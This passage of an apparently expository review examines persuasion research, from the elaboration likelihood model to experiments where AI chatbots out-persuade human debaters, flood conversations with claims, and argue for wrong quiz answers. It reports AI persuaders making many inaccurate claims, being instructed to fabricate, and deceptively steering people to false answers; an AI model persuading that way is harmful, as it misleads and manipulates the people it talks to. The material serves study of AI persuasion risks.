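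Students rated the exam from −4 to +4. Among those whose own university might adopt it, the average rating was 0.22 when Whittaker was an expert and −0.95 when he wasn't. His expertise made no significant difference among those who read that the exam would affect only Midwestern universities. This reverses the pattern in the 1981 experiment, where the source mattered mainly to uninvolved students.

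In another experiment, all the students were involved, but half had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while they read. Some read the one-page résumé and others a two-sentence summary of it. The table shows their average ratings of the exam.

| Information about Whittaker | Number to remember | Not an expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | No | −0.52 | 0.57 |
| Two sentences | Yes | −0.78 | 1.08 |
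| One page | No | −1.05 | 0.81 |
| One page | Yes | 0.65 | −0.43 |

The two-sentence summary worked whether or not students had a number to remember. The full résumé made the expert more persuasive only when students could concentrate, so using that cue took effort, as weighing arguments does. The first two rows also show that a brief mention of expertise can sway involved readers. As with the answering machine, it did so by affecting their thoughts about the letter's arguments, which were again a mix of strong and weak.

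The last row is odd because the expert did about a point worse than the non-expert. The unimodel predicts that expertise should make no difference here, since distracted students will fail to notice that Whittaker is an expert. The expert also did slightly worse among the uninvolved students in the first experiment and among distracted students in a separate one, though neither difference was significant. Kruglanski and Thompson don't explain why the expert did worse.

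Their last experiment replaced the source with a second set of arguments. It gave 174 students two one-sentence arguments for the exam, followed by a letter with six longer ones. Uninvolved students were about 1.3 points more favourable when the short arguments were strong than when they were weak, but the strength of the long arguments hardly affected them. For involved students, the strength of the long arguments made a difference of 1.6 points and that of the short ones only 0.2. The short arguments therefore had the same effect as cues in earlier experiments. The statistical support is uneven, since the interaction between involvement and the short arguments only just reached significance (F = 3.99).

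Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model have a reasonable reply to much of this. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, the same feature can play several roles, so they never defined a cue as information about the speaker. A student who works through a page of credentials to decide how far to trust a letter is examining relevant evidence, and the model predicts that involved people will do more of that. Defenders can add that uninvolved people can evaluate one-sentence arguments without much thought.

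Kruglanski and Thompson accept that a feature can play several roles, but deny that being a cue and being an argument are different roles. Experiments seem unlikely to settle this, since both sides can accommodate the results. Like Chaiken's account of heuristics, their unimodel has trouble explaining conditioning by pleasant scenery, which needn't involve any rule. Kruglanski and Thompson concede that persuasion without any reasoning might limit how widely their theory applies.

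Kruglanski and Thompson's criticism of the earlier experiments is stronger than their case for a single process. The cues in those experiments were short and the arguments long, so the results show only that involved people give less weight to a short, early piece of information when a long and clear set of arguments follows. They don't show that involved people disregard information about the source. Kruglanski and Thompson agree that dual-process models work very well in that situation, but doubt that anyone knows how common it is. The reverse can happen in a trial, where lawyers may argue at length over an expert witness's credentials before the witness makes a couple of brief points.

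### Is it a mistake to rely on the source?

Calling expertise a surface cue suggests that a more careful person would ignore it. The Bayesian account of argument disagrees. It says that people should combine what they already believed with new evidence by using Bayes' theorem:

*P*(*h* | *e*) = *P*(*h*)*P*(*e* | *h*) / [*P*(*h*)*P*(*e* | *h*) + *P*(not *h*)*P*(*e* | not *h*)].

Here *h* is a claim, *e* is the new evidence, and *P*(*h* | *e*) is how likely the claim is once we have the evidence. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an investment fund would suit her better than her pension. An independent adviser recommends the fund. If he would recommend it 80 percent of the time when it is better and 20 percent of the time when it isn't, she should now be 80 percent confident that it is better. A salesman on commission might recommend it 95 percent of the time when it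 is better and 90 percent of the time when it isn't. His recommendation should raise her confidence only to about 51 percent.

The size of her pension isn't part of the calculation. High stakes give her a reason to find out who pays the adviser and to want more confidence before she moves her money, but not to disregard what a reliable adviser thinks. On this account, involvement should make people more discriminating about sources. The involved students in the polling experiment did this when they gave more weight to the larger poll.

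*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* distinguishes two ways a source can matter, testimony and transmission. In testimony, a reliable person's belief is itself evidence for what they believe. In transmission, the source matters because they may not have passed on other evidence accurately. Most everyday persuasion probably involves both. If the nurse ignores the adviser's opinion and looks only at his table of fees, she still depends on him to have copied the fees correctly. Even if she concentrates on his arguments, she has to judge him as a source unless she can check them independently.

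Madsen and Wong (2023), in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, tested the two accounts against each other. They had 260 people read about a woman making four decisions, such as which headphones to buy or which horse to back. Half the participants read that she was knowledgeable and had a lot at stake, and the other half that she knew little and had little at stake. A man who was either trustworthy and well informed or neither then recommended one option, giving either solid evidence or just an opinion. Participants judged how likely she was to follow his recommendation.

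On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers were about 0.44 higher when the man was reliable than when he wasn't, and 0.13 higher when his argument was strong than when it was weak. Both effects appeared whether or not the woman was knowledgeable and had much at stake. Taking her knowledge and stake into account increased the explained variation in the answers only from 55 to 56 percent.

This is weak evidence about how involved people react, because the participants had no personal stake and were guessing how a fictional woman would behave. The results may reflect only what people believe about persuasion. The design also favored the man's reliability over his argument, since the experimenters used two statements to convey his reliability and put one of them last. The Bayesian account is more convincing as a standard for how people should treat sources than as a description of how they actually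 treat them.

### Having a view and having a stake

Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, pooled studies that gave people the same arguments from a credible or a less credible source and measured their attitudes at least twice afterward. Their main analysis covers 53 datasets from about 4,500 people. On average, the credible source was more persuasive by 0.35 standard deviations at first and by 0.21 later, typically after about two weeks.

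The table shows the immediate advantage of a credible source, with the number of data sets in brackets. A high stake means the issue affected people's important immediate goals or interests.

| | Low stake | High stake |
|---|---|---|
| People probably had no view yet | 0.62 (22) | 0.73 (2) |
| People probably had a view already | 0.31 (18) | 0.33 (10) |

The figures on the right are slightly higher than those on the left, and they would be much lower if involvement stopped cues from working. Already having a view seems to matter more than involvement. Kumkale and colleagues suggest that people who have a view use it to judge the message, so they need the source less, but that people who distrust their own view may still give the source a lot of weight.

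The credible source had its greatest advantage, 0.75, among people who had no view on the issue and knew little or a moderate amount about it. That advantage fell to 0.35 by the later measurement. This rapid decline fits the idea that these people had used the source as a shortcut.

These findings warrant caution for several reasons. The researchers had to judge from published descriptions how much people had at stake. The ten results for people with both a view and a high stake ranged from −0.18 to 1.50. Few of the studies varied the quality of the arguments. The exam and razor experiments are missing because they measured attitudes only once.

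The most important gap concerns people like the nurse, who has a lot at stake, no settled view and little knowledge. All 16 data sets behind the figure of 0.75 used issues in which people had little stake. The only two data sets that combined a high stake with no prior view come from one piece of research, on a topic people knew a lot about. The meta-analysis therefore contains no direct evidence about the people who may most need protection, though it also gives no reason to think that their stake alone would make them indifferent to the source.

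### What very large payments change

Most of these experiments only told people that a decision mattered. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) paid participants for correct answers. They gave reasoning problems to college students in Nairobi and offered them nothing, a normal payment for a laboratory study, or 100 times that amount, which was more than a month's income.

The problems tested four well-known errors. Base-rate neglect is forgetting how common something is, as when someone who tests positive for a rare disease overlooks that most positive results are false alarms. Anchoring is letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Failures of contingent thinking occur when people don't work out what would follow if something were true. The fourth error, intuitive reasoning, is accepting a wrong answer because it springs to mind.

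Enke and colleagues found that the 1,236 students in their study took 40 percent longer when the payment was very high, but did only slightly better or no better. The largest improvements came from relying less on intuition. The payment did not come close to eliminating the error in any of the four tasks.

The experiment tested reasoning errors without a persuader, so it can't show whether high stakes weaken surface cues. It does bear on the other half of the argument for involvement, that people who care will examine the arguments and find the flaws. The students evidently cared and worked harder, but the extra work mostly didn't help. A motivated reader may miss a flaw in an argument in the same way, especially if the argument relies on one of these errors. For example, a medical advertisement could truthfully report how many ill people a test detects but leave out how many healthy people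 it wrongly flags as ill.

The comparison has limits because the students had a reward to gain but no savings to lose. People making a big decision can also often take a week over it, look things up or ask a friend who is good with numbers. High stakes may help more than they did in Nairobi if they lead people to do these things. But people who only think longer on their own may just become more confident in the wrong answer.

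### Desire and fear

High stakes also bring strong feelings. In a 2001 theory of why people fall for scams, the marketing researchers Jeff Langenderfer and Terence Shimp argued that strong desire or fear narrows people's attention. They called this *visceral influence*. A person who badly wants a prize concentrates on it and may miss signs of fraud that would be obvious to someone who didn't care about the prize.

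Suppose a man phones the nurse, says he works for her bank, and tells her that thieves are emptying her account and she must move her savings within ten minutes. She is highly involved in this decision. But she is thinking about the thieves and the deadline, and may not ask why the bank can't freeze the account. The caller's official manner works as a cue even though she has a lot to lose.

The elaboration likelihood model can describe this as high motivation with low ability, much like the car buyer in the noisy waiting room. But the noise had nothing to do with the price of the car, whereas fear tends to grow with the size of the possible loss. If this is right, raising the stakes can make a person more motivated to think but less able to, so we can't assume that more involvement means more scrutiny.

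Large losses to scams don't confirm Langenderfer and Shimp's theory of fraud, because victims may have looked carefully and been deceived by good forgeries. A good test would vary how frightened people are while keeping the possible loss the same, and measure whether they still notice the signs of fraud. If the theory is correct, making the nurse wait an hour before the bank transfers her savings will protect her better than reminding her how much money is at stake.

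## Do AI persuaders work through arguments or through cues?

The caller who pretends to be from the nurse's bank gives her a deadline and hardly any reasons. Chatbots in recent experiments, by contrast, have mostly changed people's minds with dozens of factual claims. These claims may persuade as arguments, but their number may also act as a cue. The 1984 experiment with three or nine arguments showed that a long list can sway people who don't judge what is on it.

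### Chatbots against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was human or AI. The AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

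The table shows how many points each group of humans moved people, compared with a control group who chatted with an AI about something non-political. The last column shows how many more points the AI moved people.

| Human persuaders | Background | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers among 1,154 in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
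| 19 professional canvassers | Staff of a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semifinalists in a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 coached debaters | The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Those who returned for coaching could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. After coaching, they made about 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been due to chance. The AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters comes from an analysis within one experiment. Its lead before coaching, measured on the same basis, was 6.0 points.

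The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Shorter conversations don't explain the drop, since the AI still averaged 6.4 exchanges, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters.

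At full speed, the AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of 49 subgroups, and only two of the 14 characteristics tested reliably changed the size of that lead. It was 8.7 points among people who started out less favourable to the proposal and 3.7 among those who started out more favourable, perhaps because the second group had less room to move. It was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4). This last difference could come from either route, because people who know little have more to learn from each claim but may also be more impressed by length, like the Wisconsin students who read long and short arguments against preservation.

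### What the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it could supply more information. To test this, they measured *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader made in a conversation. The AI averaged about 37 claims at full speed and about 12 when they slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. Once they allowed for the number of claims, they detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

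This figure describes group averages, so counting claims may not predict how far a particular person moves. No one varied the number of claims alone. Slowing the AI down also shortened its messages and gave people more time to think of objections.

The coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, even though they made only four or five claims per conversation, judging from the size of their improvement, while the AI made 12. This suggests that the number of claims is not the whole explanation. The debaters may have chosen better claims or persuaded people partly through something other than facts.

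Even if the number of claims does matter, it could do so in at least three ways. Each claim might add a little to the case, as it would for someone weighing the evidence. The number might act as a cue, so that people think a proposal with so much in its favour must be a good one. Or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. If each claim independently has a 5 percent chance of being that argument, the chance that at least one of *n* claims succeeds is

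1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 46 percent for 12 claims and 85 percent for 37. The 5 percent is invented, but the calculation shows why a persuader who can keep talking has an advantage even if most claims fail. This resembles the single-flaw advantage, except that the listener may be responding to a good reason and not revealing a flaw.

Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish these explanations. They found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, which counts against the idea that people respond to length alone. But someone using a simple rule could be counting facts instead of words.

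People's ratings of their partners are slightly more helpful. Slowing the AI down lowered ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only 6 or 7 points. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come more from what it said than from how pleasant it was to talk to. It also doesn't seem to come from sounding certain, because the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did. However, people who have changed their minds may rate the arguments as strong even if something else persuaded them.

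### People could hardly tell true claims from false ones

The total number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. With only 13 groups, this is weak evidence that false claims helped. But accurate and inaccurate claims also had about the same association with persuasion and with people's sense of having learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

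Someone who studies a false claim carefully still won't notice that it is false if they have no way to check it, like the car buyer with the invented crash-test figures. Someone who ignores the content won't notice either, so missing a false claim doesn't show that a person wasn't thinking.

The pace may matter too. If a conversation with 37 claims lasted the typical 14 minutes, a new claim arrived about every 23 seconds. People could perhaps understand each claim and judge whether it would be a good reason if true, but they would have had much less chance to check whether it was true.

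Earlier experiments, published in 2025, give better evidence that giving people information persuades them. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly gave AI models one of eight sets of instructions for persuading people. The experiments included 76,977 people in the UK, 707 political issues and 19 models. Models told to focus on facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their experiences sympathetically, did worse than the basic instruction. On average, strategies that produced one more claim per conversation moved people another 0.3 points.

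The factual instructions often made models less accurate. With these instructions, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62 percent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78 percent were accurate. But false claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

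Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford as saying that if facts persuade people, that is "good news for human reasonableness". Facts did work better than several strategies aimed at people's feelings and identities. But people can respond reasonably to what they take to be facts and still end up with false beliefs, and some may have responded only to how many facts there seemed to be.

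### How much of the effect lasted

A second test is how long the effect lasts, since attitudes based on careful thought should last longer. If the AI gave people more claims than they had time to consider, while humans gave them fewer claims at a slower pace, the AI's effect should fade faster than the humans' effect.

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from the first three experiments to rate the proposals again. The 2,782 who responded had talked to their persuader five to ten months earlier, with a median of ten. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About 14 percent of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5 percent of the human persuaders' effect.

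This goes against the prediction that the AI's effect would fade faster, but it doesn't show that the AI made people think more, because the human figure is too uncertain. If the humans had also kept 14 percent of their effect, about 1.0 point would have remained, which is within the 95 percent confidence interval for their remaining effect (−1.1 to 1.9). The AI's interval, 0.4 to 3.3, ranges from almost none to about a quarter of the original change.

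The comparison between AI and humans also doesn't separate arguments from cues. In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or sympathetic questions than on facts. If those conversations worked partly through cues, the AI and human effects should both fade. The average effect might also combine a minority who thought about the AI's arguments and kept their new opinions with a majority who were briefly impressed by how much it said.

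The model also doesn't predict what share of an effect should last ten months. People hear other arguments in that time and forget the first ones. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Together the follow-ups suggest a gradual decline, though they used different AI models and issues. They make it unlikely that people were only being polite to the researchers, but the effects of persuasion through either arguments or cues could fade gradually.

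The fourth experiment in the 2026 research tested behaviour. People talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers about Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give it. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The researchers told the AI to explain concretely what individual donations achieve, which had worked in earlier research on political actions such as signing petitions. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

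When people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. This fits Petty and Cacioppo's point that a cue only has to influence someone until they act. But people who had carefully considered the charity's merits might also have felt they had already done their share. People rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how it had persuaded them, including those on emotion, commitment and facts. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, so the ratings don't show what convinced people.

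### Does talking back make people think harder?

Another way to test the model is to try to make people think more and see whether they change their minds more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4 in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They ran an experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on teachers bringing their political views into the classroom with 1,819. Control groups read or chatted about board games. Of the other participants, those who leaned one way received arguments for the other side, and neutral participants, who made up more than a quarter of the sample, received arguments for one side.

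One group read a single generic message, and a second read one tailored to their background and views. A third had a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued with them. A fourth had a *motivational interview*, in which the AI added no new arguments but asked questions that might lead people to find their own reasons to change. The researchers intended both conversations to increase elaboration, because people had to respond instead of just reading. They expected the interview to work best and the generic message worst.

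Attitudes shifted by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The generic message was about as persuasive as the tailored message and the argumentative conversation. The interview was often the least persuasive and had no reliable effect on attitudes to immigration. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points, so any benefit of interaction was probably small.

Argyle and colleagues say that theories of elaboration may need revision, but they urge caution. They are right to, because the elaboration likelihood model doesn't predict that more thinking always leads to more persuasion.

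More thinking should make strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so, but these experiments didn't vary argument quality. Someone who already disagrees may use the extra thought to come up with objections, which would cancel any gain in persuasion. It is also an assumption that people think harder when they have to type replies, since they can keep a conversation going with very little thought about immigration.

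In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, conversations were 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message with one model and 52 percent more persuasive with another. The difference from the earlier American experiments might come from newer models or longer conversations. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes in the 2025 experiments but lasted a few minutes at most in the earlier ones, where the AI's core arguments were also much the same whether it sent one message or several. Conversation may therefore help mainly when it lets the AI say more, but no one has tested this by giving people the same claims in both forms.

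### Logical language and careful readers

Outside experiments, most people who talk to a chatbot are looking for information or advice. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined which persuasive techniques five models use in such conversations. They took questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and simulated 6,000 conversations with an AI playing the user. Another AI labelled the techniques in each reply.

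When the models had no instructions to persuade, 68.9 percent of their replies contained appeals to logic, compared with 22.6 percent of 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts. The models also cited evidence more often, while the humans relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony. Mental health was an exception, where the models offered encouragement in about half of their replies.

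Poungpeth and colleagues link this contrast to the elaboration likelihood model, placing AI persuasion mostly on the central route and human persuasion nearer the peripheral one. But the routes describe how readers process a message, and this research had no human readers. A logical-looking paragraph can work as a cue, like the twenty reasons in the cigarette advertisement, and personal testimony can be an argument for someone who wants to know what taking a certain drug is like. The audit shows that AI replies give careful readers plenty to think about, but not how many people would read them carefully.

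### The same evidence, made personal

An AI can also change people's decisions without adding any evidence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 Americans with investing experience ranked three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments. The researchers had chosen companies for which any order was defensible. Each person then discussed the choice with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. After the discussion, each person ranked the companies again.

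For half the participants, the AI connected its points to their values and to circumstances such as their job, income, household and age. The companies' figures and the order of the argument stayed the same. With this personal context, 59.2 percent of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent without it, and they moved further towards the AI's choice. Matching the AI's tone to people's personalities had no reliable effect.

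People who received the personal version said the AI had influenced them more, but they didn't rate it detectably higher on correctness, intelligence, likability or trustworthiness. So the personal context probably didn't work by making the AI seem like a better source.

Using personal details may have made people think harder. Telling a teacher with two children how a company's debts could affect her savings makes the subject more relevant to her, much as telling students that an exam would start next year did. Personal details can also be part of an argument, because someone close to retirement has good reason to avoid risky shares. But the AI had to defend whichever of the six possible rankings it was given, and it would have used the same details to defend another. Details that could be used to support any ranking give a person little reason to accept a particular one, though they may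 seem to.

Personal context changed how people ranked the options, but it made no detectable difference to how much their stated likelihood of investing shifted towards the AI's choices. No one had money at stake, and when three options are close, a slight change of opinion can reverse their order. This may be why personalisation did so much more here than in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 political experiments, where it added only 0.43 points.

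### An experiment that would separate the routes

None of these experiments varied both the quality of the AI's arguments and how much the issue mattered to people. Other evidence suggests that an AI can persuade without a detailed picture of its listener. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 try to persuade a simple program that responded only to relevant information. When o3 had to find out what information and preferences the program had, it did no better than chance. But when the listeners were people, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders. Moore and colleagues suggest that such persuasion can work through rhetoric, so it remains unclear whether the listeners were weighing o3's arguments.

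An experiment could separate the routes by varying three things independently. An AI would make either five claims or thirty for a policy, and the claims would be either strong or weak, as judged beforehand by similar people thinking carefully. Half the listeners would be told that the policy would affect them next year, and half that it would apply only in another country. The conversations in all eight groups would need to take the same time and use about the same number of words, so that more claims didn't also mean a longer conversation.

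The table shows what should happen when the AI goes from five claims to thirty.

| How people respond to claims | If the claims are strong | If the claims are weak |
|---|---|---|
| They weigh each one | More persuasion | No gain, or less persuasion |
| They treat the number as a cue | More persuasion | About the same gain |
| They wait for one that suits them | More persuasion, with diminishing returns | Little gain, unless some weak claims appeal to a few people |

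All three accounts predict that more strong claims will help, so testing strong claims alone can't distinguish between them. In the experiments so far, the AI was always trying to make a good case. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to test weak claims too, by making the AI argue badly on purpose. Argyle and colleagues point out that an AI can produce many versions of a message while keeping its tone and style constant, which would make this easier than it was with human actors.

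According to the elaboration likelihood model, involved people should follow the first row and uninvolved people the second. If thirty weak claims also persuaded the people whom the policy would affect, caring about an issue would offer little protection against a persuader that can keep producing claims. If the weak claims put those people off, the result would fit the model. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with convincing but false claims to see how well involvement protects people from those.

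## Is AI less persuasive on matters people care about?

Researchers have seldom varied how much an issue matters to people and then had an AI try to persuade them. More often they have measured something related, such as how strong people's opinions are, how much they know, or whether they earn money for a correct answer. These studies offer some evidence that firmly held opinions are harder for an AI to change, but little evidence that having something at stake protects people in the same way.

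### Opinions people already hold

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate a social or political question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes, arguing a randomly assigned side. In some debates, the opponent received the person's age, gender, education, political affiliation and a few similar details.

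The experimenters had asked 60 other Americans how much they agreed with each proposition. They then sorted 30 propositions into three groups by how far the answers were from neutral on average. This measures opinion strength, which comes closest to value involvement but isn't the same. Someone can feel strongly about school uniforms without thinking her view reflects much about who she is. The measure was also assigned to topics rather than individual participants, so a participant who had never thought about a topic counted the same as one who had campaigned on it.

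Across all topics, people who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal details had 81 percent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated an ordinary human opponent. On the topics with the strongest opinions, the increase was 64 percent and not statistically significant. This estimate is too imprecise to show that the effect is weaker on those topics, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 15 percent decrease to a 216 percent increase, which includes the overall figure. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) therefore reads too much into the result when it cites it as evidence that personalisation doesn't work on strong opinions. In the analysis that Salvi and colleagues had planned in advance, the effect was significant in all three groups of topics.

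If strong opinions made people harder for both humans and AI to persuade, GPT-4's lead over human debaters could stay the same, so comparing the two could miss the effect. Participants also had to argue for a side the experimenters assigned, which people don't usually do in ordinary conversations with a chatbot. In most conditions, they ended up agreeing more with the side they were assigned.

It is also unclear whether the personal details gave GPT-4 its lead. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 with the details was not significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without them (p = 0.07, corrected from 0.04 in the original article).

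One study's results fit the idea that people with firm views are somewhat harder to persuade. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, and about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, the AI was more persuasive about the ballot measure than about the presidential race, and raised support among sceptics by nearly 15 points. These shifts happened even though participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

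For many voters, views of a presidential candidate are tied to party loyalty, a kind of value involvement. But voters have also heard a great deal about presidential candidates and probably much less about psychedelics. As in the older research on credible sources, it is hard to tell whether people resist persuasion because they care or because they already have a view.

In a well-known 2024 study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, even among people who said the belief was important to them. The AI tailored every conversation to the believer, so, as Yazan and colleagues point out, the experiment could not show that tailoring caused the effect. The large political experiments of 2025 suggest a different explanation, since they found that personalisation added little and supplying facts added much more. AI can also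 talk people into false beliefs.

### Paying people to be right

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Most quiz takers had a partner who argued for one of the answers by text chat, and about half the time it was the wrong one. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. Quiz takers knew that the partner's input might not be helpful, but they were not allowed to search the web.

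The quiz created mild outcome involvement, because people who answered wrong lost only part of a reward. People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the questions right. Accuracy was 82 percent when Claude argued for the right answer and 55 percent when it argued for the wrong one. Human partners who argued for the wrong answer lowered accuracy only to 62 percent.

People accepted bad advice even though they had a financial reason to be right. The payment may still have helped them resist it, but there was no unpaid group for comparison. In a second experiment, the AI persuader was DeepSeek v3 and the quiz included questions about finance and conspiracy theories. People scored an average of 75 percent alone, 84 percent with truthful persuasion and 58 percent with deceptive persuasion.

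Claude's emphatic language may have contributed to its persuasiveness. It used words like "completely" and "totally" more often than the human persuaders did, and Liu and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 1.5 points of its 7.6-point lead in getting people to choose the answer it argued for. If they are right, a surface cue influenced people who had a financial reason to ignore it. But no one varied the wording independently, so people may have been persuaded by something else that accompanied these words.

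Quiz takers became more suspicious of Claude. With each new question, they were about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow it to a wrong answer, while their willingness to follow it to a right answer didn't fall detectably. People followed Claude 60.5 percent of the time after a question on which they had stayed at least 80 percent sure of the right answer despite its efforts to persuade them otherwise, compared with 72.6 percent of the time after other questions. Prior knowledge is unlikely to fully explain this drop. People who catch such errors probably know more to begin with, but there was no comparable drop after they caught a human partner's errors.

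This kind of protection depends on getting several chances and already knowing some of the answers. The nurse with the pension will probably decide only once, and if she takes bad advice, she may not find out for twenty years.

### What people know about the issue

Some studies measured knowledge instead of involvement. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results about debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary stressing benefits, an AI summary stressing harms, or no summary. Each kind of summary moved attitudes toward the side it stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

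Summaries that stressed benefits had more influence on people who were less familiar with the issue. For summaries that stressed harms, familiarity made no detectable difference to attitudes. Because the pattern appeared for only one kind of summary, it is hard to draw firm conclusions from it. Trust in AI made a difference on more of the measures. People who trusted AI more changed their attitudes more after reading about benefits, and changed their intentions and policy views more after reading about harms. They may have been following a rule such as "AI is usually right". These results don't show how the summaries affect people who know little about an issue but care a lot about it.

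Yazan and colleagues studied people who had no knowledge of the issue and no stake in it. They asked 407 British participants about a fictional city, Harborview, that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which used a fixed set of counterarguments to suggest that the experts had exaggerated. Neither side offered facts, and there was no correct answer.

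Between 54 and 60 percent of the participants who first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the AI assistant, depending on the assistant's style. Only 9.5 percent of those who first rejected it later approved it. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. Their experiment can't establish that, because the assistant spoke last and the experts couldn't reply. No group heard the same counterarguments from a person, who might have been just as persuasive.

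The experimenters also tried to make some explanations more relevant by using analogies from people's jobs or hobbies. When the assistant used a neutral tone, these analogies made it less persuasive by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. By contrast, when Rahman and colleagues had an AI relate drug companies to investors' income and age, more people changed their rankings. This may be because an investor's income affects how much risk she should take, whereas a comparison with gardening doesn't give a gardener any stake in Harborview's floods.

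Genetically modified food is a more personal topic, because people can imagine eating it. Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, had 813 people in China discuss it with a DeepSeek chatbot. Their attitudes towards the food and their willingness to eat it improved whether or not the chatbot had any information about them. Personalisation helped only when it combined demographic details with the person's view of the risks, and then mainly among people who already saw the risks favourably. The study measured what people said they would eat, and every group discussed the food with the chatbot, so some of the improvement may reflect a wish to give the expected answer.

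### Money, health and politics

Another approach is to compare topics that usually differ in importance. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The AI persuader was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and a comparison group read one-sided information on cards instead of talking to it.

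In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then stake a bonus of about a dollar on their choice. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate some of a $3 bonus. In the health experiments, they chose between two fictitious supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

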